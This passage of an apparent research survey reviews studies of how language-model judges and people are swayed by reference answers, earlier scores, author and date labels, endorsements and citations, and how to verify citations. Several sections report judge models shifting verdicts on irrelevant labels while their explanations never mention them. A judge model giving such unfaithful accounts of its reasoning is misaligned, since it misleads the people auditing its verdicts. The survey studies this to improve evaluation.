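In real use, references are more often incomplete than absurd, and judges tend to follow incomplete references too closely. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that human annotators judged correct but that the reference answers did not cover. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while judges that saw retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar problem with summaries, where a judge given both a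 reference summary and the original article seemed to rely mainly on the reference and so objected to correct sentences. For questions with only one right answer, however, a reference was more useful than the source material.

### Judges that see an earlier score

Irrelevant information can also influence judges' verdicts. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt added that the answer was a revision and gave a score for an earlier attempt, which was actually a random number below the pass mark.

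Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in that version. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, which lowered the share of answers that passed by 22 and 14 percentage points, respectively. Llama-3.1-8B's scores hardly changed.

Because every earlier score was a fail, the drop may reflect suspicion of a previously rejected answer more than a tendency to follow the number itself. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 responded almost the same way whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. A second experiment, in which GPT-4.1 sorted 219 business messages into three categories, gives better evidence that a judge can follow an earlier result. When the prompt included a wrong label from an earlier check, GPT-4.1's agreement with that label rose from 11% to 19%, and its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%.

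Kapetanovic and colleagues also told GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier results. For one summary they tested repeatedly, the average score still fell by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the instruction. The instruction worked on the 219 messages, where accuracy was 74% with or without the wrong label. It was only partly effective on another 222 messages, all of which an older classifier had labelled wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 30% of these when it could not see the old label and 23% when it could. An instruction that works on one task may therefore fail on another, even with the same model.

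### What decides whether a judge follows the signal

How certain the judge already is probably matters most. Lee and colleagues' judges resisted references that contradicted well-established facts, but few models are likely to know which RFC replaced which. Metales and colleagues found the same contrast between invented people and known facts.

The way the prompt presents the information also matters. An "amendment record lookup" sounds authoritative, but when the same line was presented as an unverified note, Gemini and GPT-5.5 went back to the texts. Shah and colleagues' warning may have worked more reliably than Kapetanovic and colleagues' because it gave the judge a specific reason for doubt, whereas Kapetanovic and colleagues only told the judge to ignore the earlier results. Shah and colleagues' judge also had the contradicting evidence in view, which could explain the difference. Yin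 and colleagues' successful warning about fake references also explained what was wrong with the cue.

Models may check reassuring information less carefully than accusations. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models code and notes from an analysis tool, and asked them to look for security flaws. A false note that a safety check was present made several models miss real flaws. A false note that a check was missing usually did no harm, because the models looked for the check and found it. When Liu and Gao asked one model to verify the notes directly, it refuted both kinds about equally often. It apparently could have tested most of the reassuring notes during the original task but often didn't.

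"In force" is a reassurance of this kind, and so is a citation supporting a claim. Judges also followed a low earlier score, which is not a reassurance, perhaps because a bare number doesn't point to a fault they could look for. Liu and Gao found that instructions in the main prompt did not reliably make models more careful. Checking each note in a separate call, then showing the model which notes had failed, clearly helped one of the two models they tested.

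## Which features of a source sway judges, and whether they say so

A reference gives a judge information such as the work's author, institution and date, and whether it concerns the claim. Researchers who vary these separately find that the date and the type of source can both change a verdict, and that judges seldom mention either in their explanations. Most of the evidence comes from older or smaller models, and some comes from models answering questions rather than judging answers.

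### Swapping labels on the same two answers

In *The Silent Judge* (2025), Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between two texts and briefly give a reason. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. They labelled one text in each pair as the work of, for example, "a human expert in the field" and the other as coming from an unknown source, then swapped the labels and asked again.

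A judge that ignored the labels would choose the first answer equally often after they were swapped. GPT-4o chose it in 62% of the ELI5 pairs when it had the expert label and in 44% when the other answer did, a shift of 18 points. Dates had a larger effect on GPT-4o. It chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when the labels dated that answer to 2025 and the other to 1950, and in 42% when the dates were swapped, a shift of 30 points. Gemini's shift was 16 points.

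These are net figures, so the expert label changed at least 18 of the 100 verdicts and possibly more.

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges rank experts first, then humans, language models and unknown sources. The evidence for ranking language models above unknown sources is weak. The shifts between these two labels were only 4 or 5 points, and five changed verdicts out of 100 can't reach significance on the McNemar test even if all five go the same way, but all four shifts favoured the language model. The expert label was tested only with GPT-4o on ELI5, and only against an unknown source, so no judge compared an expert with an ordinary human.

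Mentioning a language model in either label also seems to have weakened Gemini's tendency to choose the first story. When the second story came from an unknown source, Gemini chose the first in 85% of pairs if the first was labelled "human" and in 58% if it was labelled "language model". When the first story came from an unknown source, Gemini chose it in 79% of pairs if the second was labelled "human" and in 53% if the second was labelled "language model". A test that changed only the first label would therefore have shown a false 27-point bias toward human authors, while one that changed only the second would have suggested a preference for language models. Swapping the labels cancels out this effect.

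A larger follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, used six judges and added labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. The table shows the results for the short stories. Each cell gives the shift, in percentage points, towards the first label in the heading, followed by the share of explanations that mentioned the label.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
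|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0% | 16 / 0% | 8 / 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1% | 7 / 0% | 19 / 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 0% | 45 / 1.5% | 35 / 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 / 5% | 25 / 0% | 74 / 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0% | 25 / 0% | 65 / 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 / 0% | 11 / 0% | 46 / 5.5% |

Large models were affected too, and Qwen3 235B had the largest shift for education. Judges also tended to favour older authors, with a 29-point shift for Claude 3 Haiku. Gender and ethnicity labels produced only small shifts in no consistent direction.

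Some of these shifts are easier to defend than others. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, so a judge that can't check it has some reason to prefer a newer one. The labels also came from the evaluation prompt, not from the writer of the answer. But the date is almost no help to a judge comparing two stories it can read. Even so, the average shift was larger for stories (23 points) than for factual answers (18), perhaps because stories contain less that would settle which is better.

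### Institutions, and the effect of repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used invented facts to ensure that the source was the only reason to prefer one version over another. They showed 13 open models, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to say which version was right. The source preference is the change in the probability of an answer once the tables have named sources:

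source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources)

Schuster and colleagues measured how much a model's preference between two conflicting tables changes when it is told their sources. If the model gives table A's answer a probability of 50% without sources, and 60% when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 10 points. They averaged this over 7,440 conflicts, showing the tables in both orders each time.

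All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". That phrase draws attention to the missing source, as does the "unknown source" label in the swap experiments, so the result may not apply to an answer that has no citation. When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and government agencies came first overall. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. Adding an academic title to a person's name had only a weak effect.

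Repetition could reverse these preferences. When Schuster and colleagues set a government agency's table against two copies of a social media user's table, every model favoured the social media version, even though the second copy came from the same user and added no support. Preferences moved by an average of 30 points. They moved by 34 points when the two copies came from different users, but by only 6 when both users' names appeared above a single table. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, not to the number of sources. An answer that restates a cited claim in its introduction and summary might benefit in the same way, though Schuster and colleagues did not test the repetition of single sentences.

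Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without the repeated table and added a prompt about credibility. In the comparison between a government agency and no source, this reduced the effect of repetition from 46 points to 10 and the preference for the agency from 30 to 22.

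### Endorsements from students and experts

The label-swap studies treat "expert" as a single category, but Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, compared four levels of expertise. They gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each followed by one line saying that a person at a certain level thought the answer was, for example, B. The line gave no reasons, and the endorsed answer was right in some versions and wrong in others.

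The clearest results came from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model answered 54.3% correctly without an endorsement. The table shows how much its accuracy changed with an endorsement, in percentage points, and the last column averages the two changes.

| Endorser | Right answer endorsed | Wrong answer endorsed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 | −7.3 |
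| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 | −4.1 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 | +1.2 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 | +1.3 |

The physician's endorsement had a strong effect whether it was right or wrong, and a wrong one also made the model more confident in its answers. Mammen and colleagues describe the effect of a correct endorsement from a first-year student as near zero, but their table shows a fall of almost 13 points. Two Gemma models also lost 8 or 9 points in that condition, perhaps because they treated a beginner's endorsement as a reason to choose a different answer.

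Some models did not follow this pattern on the mathematics questions. Llama 3.1 8B responded about equally to wrong endorsements from undergraduates, graduate students and professors, and Qwen 2.5 14B was 11 points more accurate when a professor endorsed a wrong answer than when nobody endorsed anything. These results are weak evidence about whether models abandon what they know, because baseline accuracy on this set was only 18% to 36% and several models were close to guessing. Mammen and colleagues took each answer from the probabilities of the answer letters, so the models had no chance to work through the problem. Their finding that reasoning models are just as susceptible therefore doesn't show how those models respond when they can reason first.

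Writing style may affect models through some of the same internal processes as a professional title. Mammen and colleagues measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between answers written in the style of a professor and those written in the style of a high-school student, with no titles attached. Subtracting this difference from the models' activity made them less likely to follow a physician's wrong endorsement. The explanation is tentative because they don't report whether subtracting an unrelated direction has the same effect, but it is another reason to control for scholarly tone when testing citations.

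The experiment also lacks a condition with an endorsement from a person of unstated rank, so it is hard to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of hearing any opinion. That distinction can matter greatly. *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* describes a legal model that ranked second-safest on a standard test of resistance to authority. Under a sequence of challenges, it kept its answer on fewer than 7% of items, and it changed most of its correct answers after ordinary disagreement, before anyone mentioned a professional credential.

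Some legal authorities, such as a binding precedent, should change a verdict. *AFL-Law*, a set of tests based on 100 Indian Supreme Court cases, therefore uses only authority cues with no legal bearing on the case.

### Why expertise can matter when journal prestige doesn't

AuthorityBench found no systematic effect of journal prestige, whereas a physician's endorsement had a large effect. The two results may be compatible, because AuthorityBench's prestige results combine true and false claims, which can hide an effect, as the last column of the table above shows. Changing the endorser from a first-year student to a physician raised accuracy by 51 points when the endorsement was right and lowered it by 34 when it was wrong, so the average of the two changed by less than 9.

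The contrasts also differ in kind. A physician is much more likely than a first-year student to answer a medical question correctly, whereas a famous journal and an obscure one are both scholarly publications. Schuster and colleagues likewise found clearer preferences between types of source than for academic titles within a type. The titles they tested were irrelevant to the disputed facts, since a professor is no more likely than anyone else to know a fictional person's nationality. Expertise may sway judges mainly when it matches the question, and a journal's prestige is a poor guide to whether it does.

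A journal's name also conveys its reputation only if the model recognises it, while words like "expert" and "professor" state the rank explicitly. This could explain why newspaper circulation mattered in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, where the prompt stated it. But Schuster and colleagues cite work by Khan and others (2026), who found that in other settings language-model agents favour some real news, academic and shopping sources over others of the same type.

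### Relevance, and what models take it to mean

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), an influential early study, suggested that a text's relevance affects models' answers much more than whether it has references. The researchers collected web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A model saw one paragraph for each side and answered yes or no using only those texts. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that the paragraph supported.

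Wan and colleagues then had another model edit the paragraphs, and compared each edit with the harmless addition of "Thanks for reading!" Adding scientific references made no difference or slightly lowered the win rate. Adding an opening line stating which question the text was about raised the win rate substantially, even though it supplied no evidence.

The finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates and so tested references within a text, not the identity of its source. They used models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. GPT-4, probably the strongest, was the only model for which similarity between question and paragraph did not strongly predict the win rate.

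Citations considerably affected judges in later experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Lukassen and colleagues, though in opposite directions. These results don't support the idea that references hardly matter.

More recent work suggests that models recognise relevance only roughly. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the probability of a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain type of cell. The models received up to 16 real experimental results, which biologists had ranked by relevance. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 could tell likely hypotheses from unlikely ones fairly well, but their stated probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time.

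In the drug experiments, every model gave too little weight to results from a different drug that works by the same mechanism. Most gave too much weight to summaries of genome-wide activity, which bear only indirectly on the gene in question. A judge could make a similar mistake with citations by trusting a paper that shares the claim's vocabulary over one that offers better evidence in different words. Igoe and colleagues did not test this, because their prompts contained results without authors or journals.

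### What judges write about the source

None of the roughly 3,400 explanations in *The Silent Judge* mentioned a label. The judges justified their choices by the answer's clarity or completeness, including in the experiment where swapping the dates moved GPT-4o's verdicts by 30 points.

In the larger study, most judges' explanations also left out the labels, but Gemma and Qwen often mentioned them when comparing factual answers. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations and Qwen in 57%, and the date still shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points. They mentioned ethnicity in 25% and 46% of explanations, but it shifted their verdicts by only 0 and 3 points. An auditor who relied on the explanations would suspect Qwen of favouring writers by ethnicity and miss Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point preference for stories dated 2025.

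Marioriyad and colleagues use "acknowledgement rate" for the share of explanations that mention the label. The rate is most informative when it is very low. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the date in its 200 explanations for the stories, so it did not acknowledge the date in any case where its verdict changed. A high rate is harder to interpret because it covers all explanations, including those for verdicts that did not change, and because a judge that writes "the newer answer is more current" may count the same as one that writes "the date is irrelevant". Neither study describes how the researchers identified a mention.

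The reply format may have encouraged judges to leave out what had influenced them. The judge gave its choice before its reason, so it was justifying a decision it had already made. It also had to explain why the chosen answer was better, not what had influenced the verdict. Having the judge reason first might help, but Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier research in which reasoning models followed hints without mentioning them.

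The influence of citations may be easier to spot in judges' explanations than that of author labels. Ye and colleagues observed that judges in CALM openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones. A citation is part of the answer, and good sourcing is an acceptable reason to prefer it, whereas few evaluation instructions would allow a preference based on the author's age. Still, a judge that praises an answer's references might have chosen that answer without them.

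Asking a model which sources it trusts does not reliably show which ones it will follow. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated credibility ratings with their behaviour in 195 cases. In 139, the stated preference went in the same direction as the behaviour but was stronger, and in 38 it was the reverse. For example, Gemma 3 27B favoured younger people's versions of the facts but rated older people as more credible. Wan and colleagues similarly found that models' ratings of how convincing a paragraph was hardly predicted which paragraph they would follow.

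An auditor can therefore use a judge's explanations to find possible influences, but not to rule them out. To test an author label, the auditor can swap it between the two answers and count how many verdicts change. The auditor can do the same with a citation that fits both answers by attaching it to each in turn.

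## How human readers and reviewers respond to citations

People tend to trust an answer slightly more when it has citations, and they rarely look at the cited sources. Neither finding shows that citations make readers check less, because the same readers might examine uncited answers even less closely. To test whether citations have this effect, an experimenter has to add them to randomly chosen answers and record what readers do. Most of the evidence on expert reviewers comes from counts of bad references in published papers, which show what reviewers missed but not why they missed it.

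### Trust in a cited answer

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations, chosen at random. Some participants got links that a Google search had found for the answer, and others got links from other people's questions.

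Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, and five citations did no better than one. The main text gives most effects only in a chart, but the test comparing the three groups, F(2, 3037) = 10.23, allows a rough calculation. The share of the variation in ratings that the number of citations explains is

η² = (2 × 10.23) / (2 × 10.23 + 3037) ≈ 0.007,

or less than 1%. If one and five citations raised trust equally, the increase was about 0.4 points, from an average of 7.73 without citations. The test also counts about 3,040 ratings as separate evidence, although each person gave ten of them, so the result is less certain than its p-value suggests.

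Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones did. But participants saw each citation only as a number unless they moved the mouse over it to see the web address, so those who didn't couldn't tell a random link from a relevant one. The experiment therefore shows that people trust an answer more when it has citations they haven't checked, which is a weaker finding than if they had accepted citations they could see were irrelevant. When participants did look at a random link, their average trust was 7.55, slightly but not significantly below the average for uncited answers.

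In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 people, chosen to resemble the US adult population. Participants read answers from Google's AI search to nine questions on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group saw the answers without references, and another saw the same text with clickable links. Both groups rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

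References raised the score by 0.091 points. The standard deviation was about 1.25, so the effect was about 0.07 standard deviations, compared with about 0.17 in the smaller experiment. The main analysis also treats each person's ratings as separate evidence, so the near certainty it reports may be overstated. When Li and Aral reshuffled the group assignments 500 times, a difference this large came up by chance in 3% of the reshuffles. The effect is probably real but small, and the evidence is not overwhelming.

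The paper's best-known claim is that references increase trust even when they are invalid. To test this, Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one, then compared each person's ratings of answers with and without a bad link. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

| Type of bad link | Change in trust compared with valid links | 95% interval |
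|---|---|---|
| Either type | −0.021 | −0.05 to 0.01 |
| Broken (five questions) | −0.021 | −0.05 to 0.01 |
| Irrelevant (two questions) | −0.009 | −0.14 to 0.12 |

A broken link made little or no difference. The result for irrelevant links is much less informative, because the interval includes a loss larger than the whole 0.091-point benefit of having references. The test also changed only one link per answer, so we can't infer from it how people would respond to an answer with only bad references.

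References had a larger effect on people without a college degree and on people who did not work in technology. References significantly increased trust on three of the nine questions, the ones about jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of police, and inflation.

### Preference for the answer with more citations

People also choose between answers, as judges do in pairwise comparisons. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes on a public website where users typed a question, read answers from two unnamed models with web search, and picked the better one. The researchers then estimated how features of the answers related to the votes, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results:

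P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B + βx))).

Here θ_A and θ_B are the general strengths of the two models, *x* is the normalised difference between their answers on some feature, and β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The last column of the table gives A's chance of winning against an equally strong model when *x* is 1.

| Feature that answer A has more of | β | A's chance of winning |
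|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims with a supporting citation | 0.285 | 57% |
| Claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.273 | 57% |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users may be responding to the mere presence of citations. They stress that the analysis is correlational, because nobody added citations at random. The model strengths account for average differences between systems, but on a particular question, a search that finds more pages could lead to both a better answer and more citations.

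"Irrelevant" also covers milder failures here than in Ding and colleagues' experiment, including sources loosely related to the claim and claims that go slightly beyond what the source supports. A user could reasonably find some of those links useful. A language model assigned the labels, and only for about 800 conversations. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with the votes.

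Users tended to prefer answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and to reject those that cited Wikipedia. These associations were much weaker than the one for the number of citations (absolute β between 0.057 and 0.073). Miroyan and colleagues read some of the rejected answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or out of date for questions about recent events. If so, users were partly judging whether the source suited the question.

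### How often readers check

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants inspected citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 inspected at least one. These figures probably overstate checking, because hovering over a citation to see its web address counted as inspecting it. A reader may be able to tell from the address that a link is irrelevant, but has to read a relevant page to check whether it supports the claim.

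Checking was rare, but this result can't show that citations caused people to check less. Participants without citations had no links to inspect, and Ding and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked up an answer elsewhere.

Participants also gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had inspected. Ding and colleagues' abstract describes this as a decrease in trust when people checked, but participants chose which citations to inspect. Someone who already doubted an answer had more reason to look, as the theory being tested predicts. Men, liberals and city-dwellers also inspected more citations, so the people who checked differed from those who didn't. Controlling for such characteristics can't remove a difference in how doubtful a particular answer seemed. In some cases the check itself must have lowered trust, because it revealed a random link. An experiment could separate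 the effect of checking from that of earlier doubt by choosing at random which citations people had to open.

Li and Aral's experiment is better suited to the question because they assigned references at random and recorded time and clicks. People who saw references spent 5.9 seconds longer on each page and clicked 0.33 more times than people who saw the same answers without them. We would expect the opposite if references made readers stop looking.

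The measures are crude, though. The click count covered the whole page, including the rating questions, and readers may have spent the extra seconds looking over the links. A reader could spend longer on the page and still think less about whether the claim was true. Bad links had no detectable effect on time or clicks, and people whose first answer contained a bad link did not trust that answer or the later ones any less.

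Li and Aral also found that people who trusted an answer more spent less time on it, and suggest that trust may lead to less critical reading. The relationship is very weak: each extra point of trust was associated with 1.1 fewer seconds, and trust explained about 0.1% of the variation in time. Time is also a poor measure of scrutiny. In another of their groups, which saw answers with doubtful statements highlighted, people trusted the answers less but also spent five fewer seconds on them. The highlighting may have saved them the effort of finding the weak points.

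### What reviewers miss

Fabricated citations sometimes get past expert reviewers. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, audited the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found fabricated citations in 53 of them (1.1%).

To turn this figure into the rate at which reviewers miss fabrications, we would need to know how many they caught. The rate would be half if they had caught fabricated citations in another 53 submissions, but about a tenth if they had caught them in 500. Authors may also have added some references to the final version after the reviews. And the audit didn't compare cited claims with uncited ones, so we can't tell from it whether reviewers checked less carefully because a reference was there.

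*GhostCite* reports a similar rate from a larger audit of 56,381 papers at eight machine-learning and security venues. Its researchers manually checked the references that a program had flagged and confirmed invalid ones in 604 papers, or 1.07%. The rate averaged 0.89% between 2020 and 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. The program flagged titles it could not trace, so it would miss a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't contain. Citation problems also predate language models. *GhostCite* describes early studies that found references to non-existent works, and an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that authors copy a substantial fraction of their references from other papers without consulting the original.

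The same audit suggests why reviewers might not check references. At the overall rate, a reviewer who looked up every reference, perhaps 30 to 50 per paper, would find an invalid one in about 1 of every 93 papers. The 16-person *GhostCite* team took about a month to verify the 2,530 flagged references. Submitted papers may contain more fabrications than published ones, but most checks would still find nothing wrong.

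*GhostCite* also includes a survey of researchers with 94 valid responses. Of those who review papers, 76.7% said they do not thoroughly check references. Of those who write papers, 41.5% admitted to copying reference entries into their papers without checking them. Of all respondents, 74.5% thought peer review was ineffective at catching citation errors, and 70.2% strongly supported automated checks. These are self-reports from a small sample. For the question about reviewing, sampling error alone would be about nine percentage points either way even if all 94 had answered.

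The survey and the mouse data from the chatbot experiment both show that checking is uncommon. Citations could still reduce scrutiny in peer review if reviewers tend to question an uncited claim but let the same claim pass once it has a reference they haven't opened. Neither the audits nor the survey tests this. A direct test would send some reviewers a manuscript containing a false claim with no reference, send others the same manuscript with a fabricated reference attached to the claim, and count how many in each group objected to it.

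### The same test for people and judges

In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the same experiment on people and language-model judges, using authorship labels rather than citations. They took 150 health questions, each with one answer from a human professional and one from GPT-4o, and labelled the answers as human-authored or AI-generated regardless of who wrote them. Forty people without medical training each rated 12 answers while a camera tracked their eyes. Eight language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated answers using the same five-point trust questions.

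The table shows the average trust scores from the 40 people.

| True author | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

On average, people trusted an answer 0.13 points more when it had the human label and 0.23 points more when GPT-4o had written it. Sun and colleagues describe the true author's effect as the smaller of the two, but their averages show it was larger. People trusted GPT-4o's answers with the AI label more than the professionals' answers with the human label. In related work, Sun, Ma and colleagues report the same two tendencies from a survey of 142 people and a laboratory study of 40.

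All eight judges also gave higher scores to answers with the human label, and most of the differences were significant. All eight preferred the answers GPT-4o had written. The judges and the people agreed on the direction of both effects.

The eye-tracking data come closer than the citation studies to showing that information about a source changes how people read. Participants looked at the label more often when it was "human" and at the answer more often when the label was "AI". Sun and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny of content from a less trusted source. But the human participants never saw a neutral label, so we can't tell whether the human label made them read less or the AI label made them read more. They could also have looked at the answer more often because it was harder to follow.

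For the models, Sun and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much each piece of the prompt contributes to the model's next step. They used six open models, some of them smaller than the judges, and divided the attention on the label and on the answer by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in each:

log ratio = log(attention per token on the label / attention per token on the answer).

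The log ratio was above zero for every model, and higher with the human label than with the AI label. Sun and colleagues call this label-dominant attention, but the term can mislead because the ratio compares attention per token, not total attention. Suppose a 5-token label gets 5% of a model's attention and a 300-token answer gets 60%. The label gets 1% per token and the answer 0.2%, so the log ratio is log 5, or about 1.6, even though the answer gets twelve times as much attention in total.

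A control condition further weakens the comparison with human gaze. Sun and colleagues replaced the author in the label with the meaningless word "TAG", and this label received the most attention from the models. A model can therefore attend to a label because it is odd, without trusting it. The researchers also measured each model's uncertainty by how evenly it spread probability over the five possible scores. Uncertainty was highest with the AI label and about equal with the human and meaningless ones. This suggests that the AI label lowered the models' certainty more than the human label raised it. Sun and colleagues caution that attention and gaze are different things, and that neither establishes the cause of a rating.

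*Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people and language models judge fallacies in arguments, reports that cues about the source biased people more than they biased the models.

### How people and judges compare

People and judges respond to citations most similarly in pairwise preferences. Users of Search Arena favoured answers with more citations, and so did the three judges that Zhao and colleagues tested on equally good answers. In both cases the links or source texts were real.

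Li and Aral's participants barely reacted to a broken link, whereas the newer judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues strongly penalized answers with invented citations. How the citations appeared may explain much of this difference. The invented references were in plain view and often out of place, while a broken link looks normal until someone clicks on it. Nobody has shown people and judges the same invented references in the same format.

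The effects on people also look smaller than those on language-model judges. Suppose readers accept an answer when their trust in it exceeds some cut-off, and accept half of all uncited answers. The shift that Li and Aral measured would raise acceptance from 50% to about 53%, and the shift in Ding and colleagues' experiment would raise it to about 57%. By comparison, adding a citation in Lukassen and colleagues' experiment changed an answer's share of the verdicts by between 6 and 39 percentage points, mostly downwards. The comparison is rough because the tasks and materials differed and the people gave ratings, not verdicts.

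People can open a cited link, though they seldom do, while a language-model judge may have no search tool. A reviewer who knows a field well may also recognise, without looking anything up, that a cited paper doesn't exist or that it found the opposite of what is claimed. The reviewer surveys don't measure how often this happens, and the trust experiments recruited members of the public.

People also get tired. In every group in Li and Aral's experiment, participants spent the most time on the first question. The group with references took longer than the others over the first three questions, but the difference later shrank, even though there were only nine questions. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate with language models, describes a similar decline among people hired to verify a model's labels, who start to agree passively as they tire. The paper suggests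 planting errors among the labels and rewarding the people who find them. A language-model judge that gets each answer in a fresh conversation doesn't have this problem, but it can repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

The biggest practical difference is that experimenters can measure the effect more precisely in language-model judges than in people. A person who has rated an answer once may remember it, so Sun and colleagues never showed a participant the same answer with both labels and could only compare averages across different answers and people. A language-model judge has no memory between conversations, so an operator can run a matched test on every answer. AuthorityBench used more than 200,000 prompts, while Ding and colleagues' experiment produced about 3,040 ratings.

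### Why agreement with people is not enough

Developers often check a judge by measuring its agreement with human preferences. If people favour answers with more citations, a judge that shares this bias will score well because of it.

In an invented example, human voters compare 200 pairs of answers. The better answer has more citations in 100 pairs, and the worse answer has more in the other 100. The voters choose the better answer in 90 pairs of the first group but only 40 of the second. A perfect judge, which always chooses the better answer, agrees with the voters on 130 pairs, or 65%. A judge that just counts citations agrees with them on 90 pairs in the first group and 60 in the second, or 75%. Measured by agreement with voters, the citation-counting judge looks better than the perfect one, even though it picks the worse answer half the time.

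When three experts judged 100 of the Search Arena comparisons, they agreed with the original voter only 68% of the time, excluding ties. Miroyan and colleagues don't treat the votes as correct answers, partly because only the user knows what the question was meant to find out. So although the votes are a good record of what users like, they are a poor test of whether a judge is right.

The problem becomes harder to detect if developers train the judge on the same votes. A judge trained on Search Arena votes could learn to associate irrelevant citations with winning, and then appear accurate on new votes from the same site. Sun and colleagues raise the same concern about author labels, though they did not train a model to test it. Miroyan and colleagues suggest combining the votes with separate measures of factual accuracy and of whether each citation supports its claim. In one experiment,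 they compared a model with web search against the same model without it in a general chat setting, and turned off the inline citations so that these would not bias the vote.

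## How to check that a citation exists and supports the claim

An operator can check directly whether each cited work exists and supports the claim, which human votes can't show. Checking that a work exists mostly means searching catalogues, and the typical mistake is to flag a real work that the search missed. To check support, the operator reads the cited passage. Mistakes here typically come from accepting a passage that is on the right topic but doesn't establish the claim.

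### Looking up a reference

An existence check starts by splitting the reference into title, authors, venue and year. CiteVerifier, the program used in the *GhostCite* audit, does this with a standard parser and uses a language model as backup. It then searches for the title in its saved results, then in academic databases (Google Scholar and DBLP, a computer-science bibliography), and finally on the open web. If it finds nothing, it has a language model parse the reference again, in case a garbled title caused the failure, and repeats the search.

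CiteVerifier accepts a reference if the similarity score between its title and a title found in the search is above 0.9, which allows for a difference of one or two words in a long title. Only 0.4% of references in published papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of references that language models produced on request.

The operator should compare the other fields as well as the title, because a real title with the wrong authors also scores 1.0. This applies even when the reference has a working DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), since an invented reference can have the DOI of a different paper. A database can also list a paper that doesn't exist. *GhostCite* describes a reference about hardware security that Google Scholar listed only because other papers had cited it, although the journal's archive contained no such article.

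Some mismatches are minor. Naboulsi counts a citation as real if it gives the wrong year or venue for a real work, but as fabricated if it pairs a real title with another work's authors, because no such work exists.

A work may exist even if the search doesn't find it. Of the 2,530 references that CiteVerifier flagged in published papers, 51% were valid academic works, 19% were websites, code repositories or other non-academic sources, and 29% were invalid. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend flagging a reference only if several databases all lack it or if the record found contradicts it. If just one database lacks it, the result should be "uncertain" and a person should check the reference.

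### Language models as reference checkers

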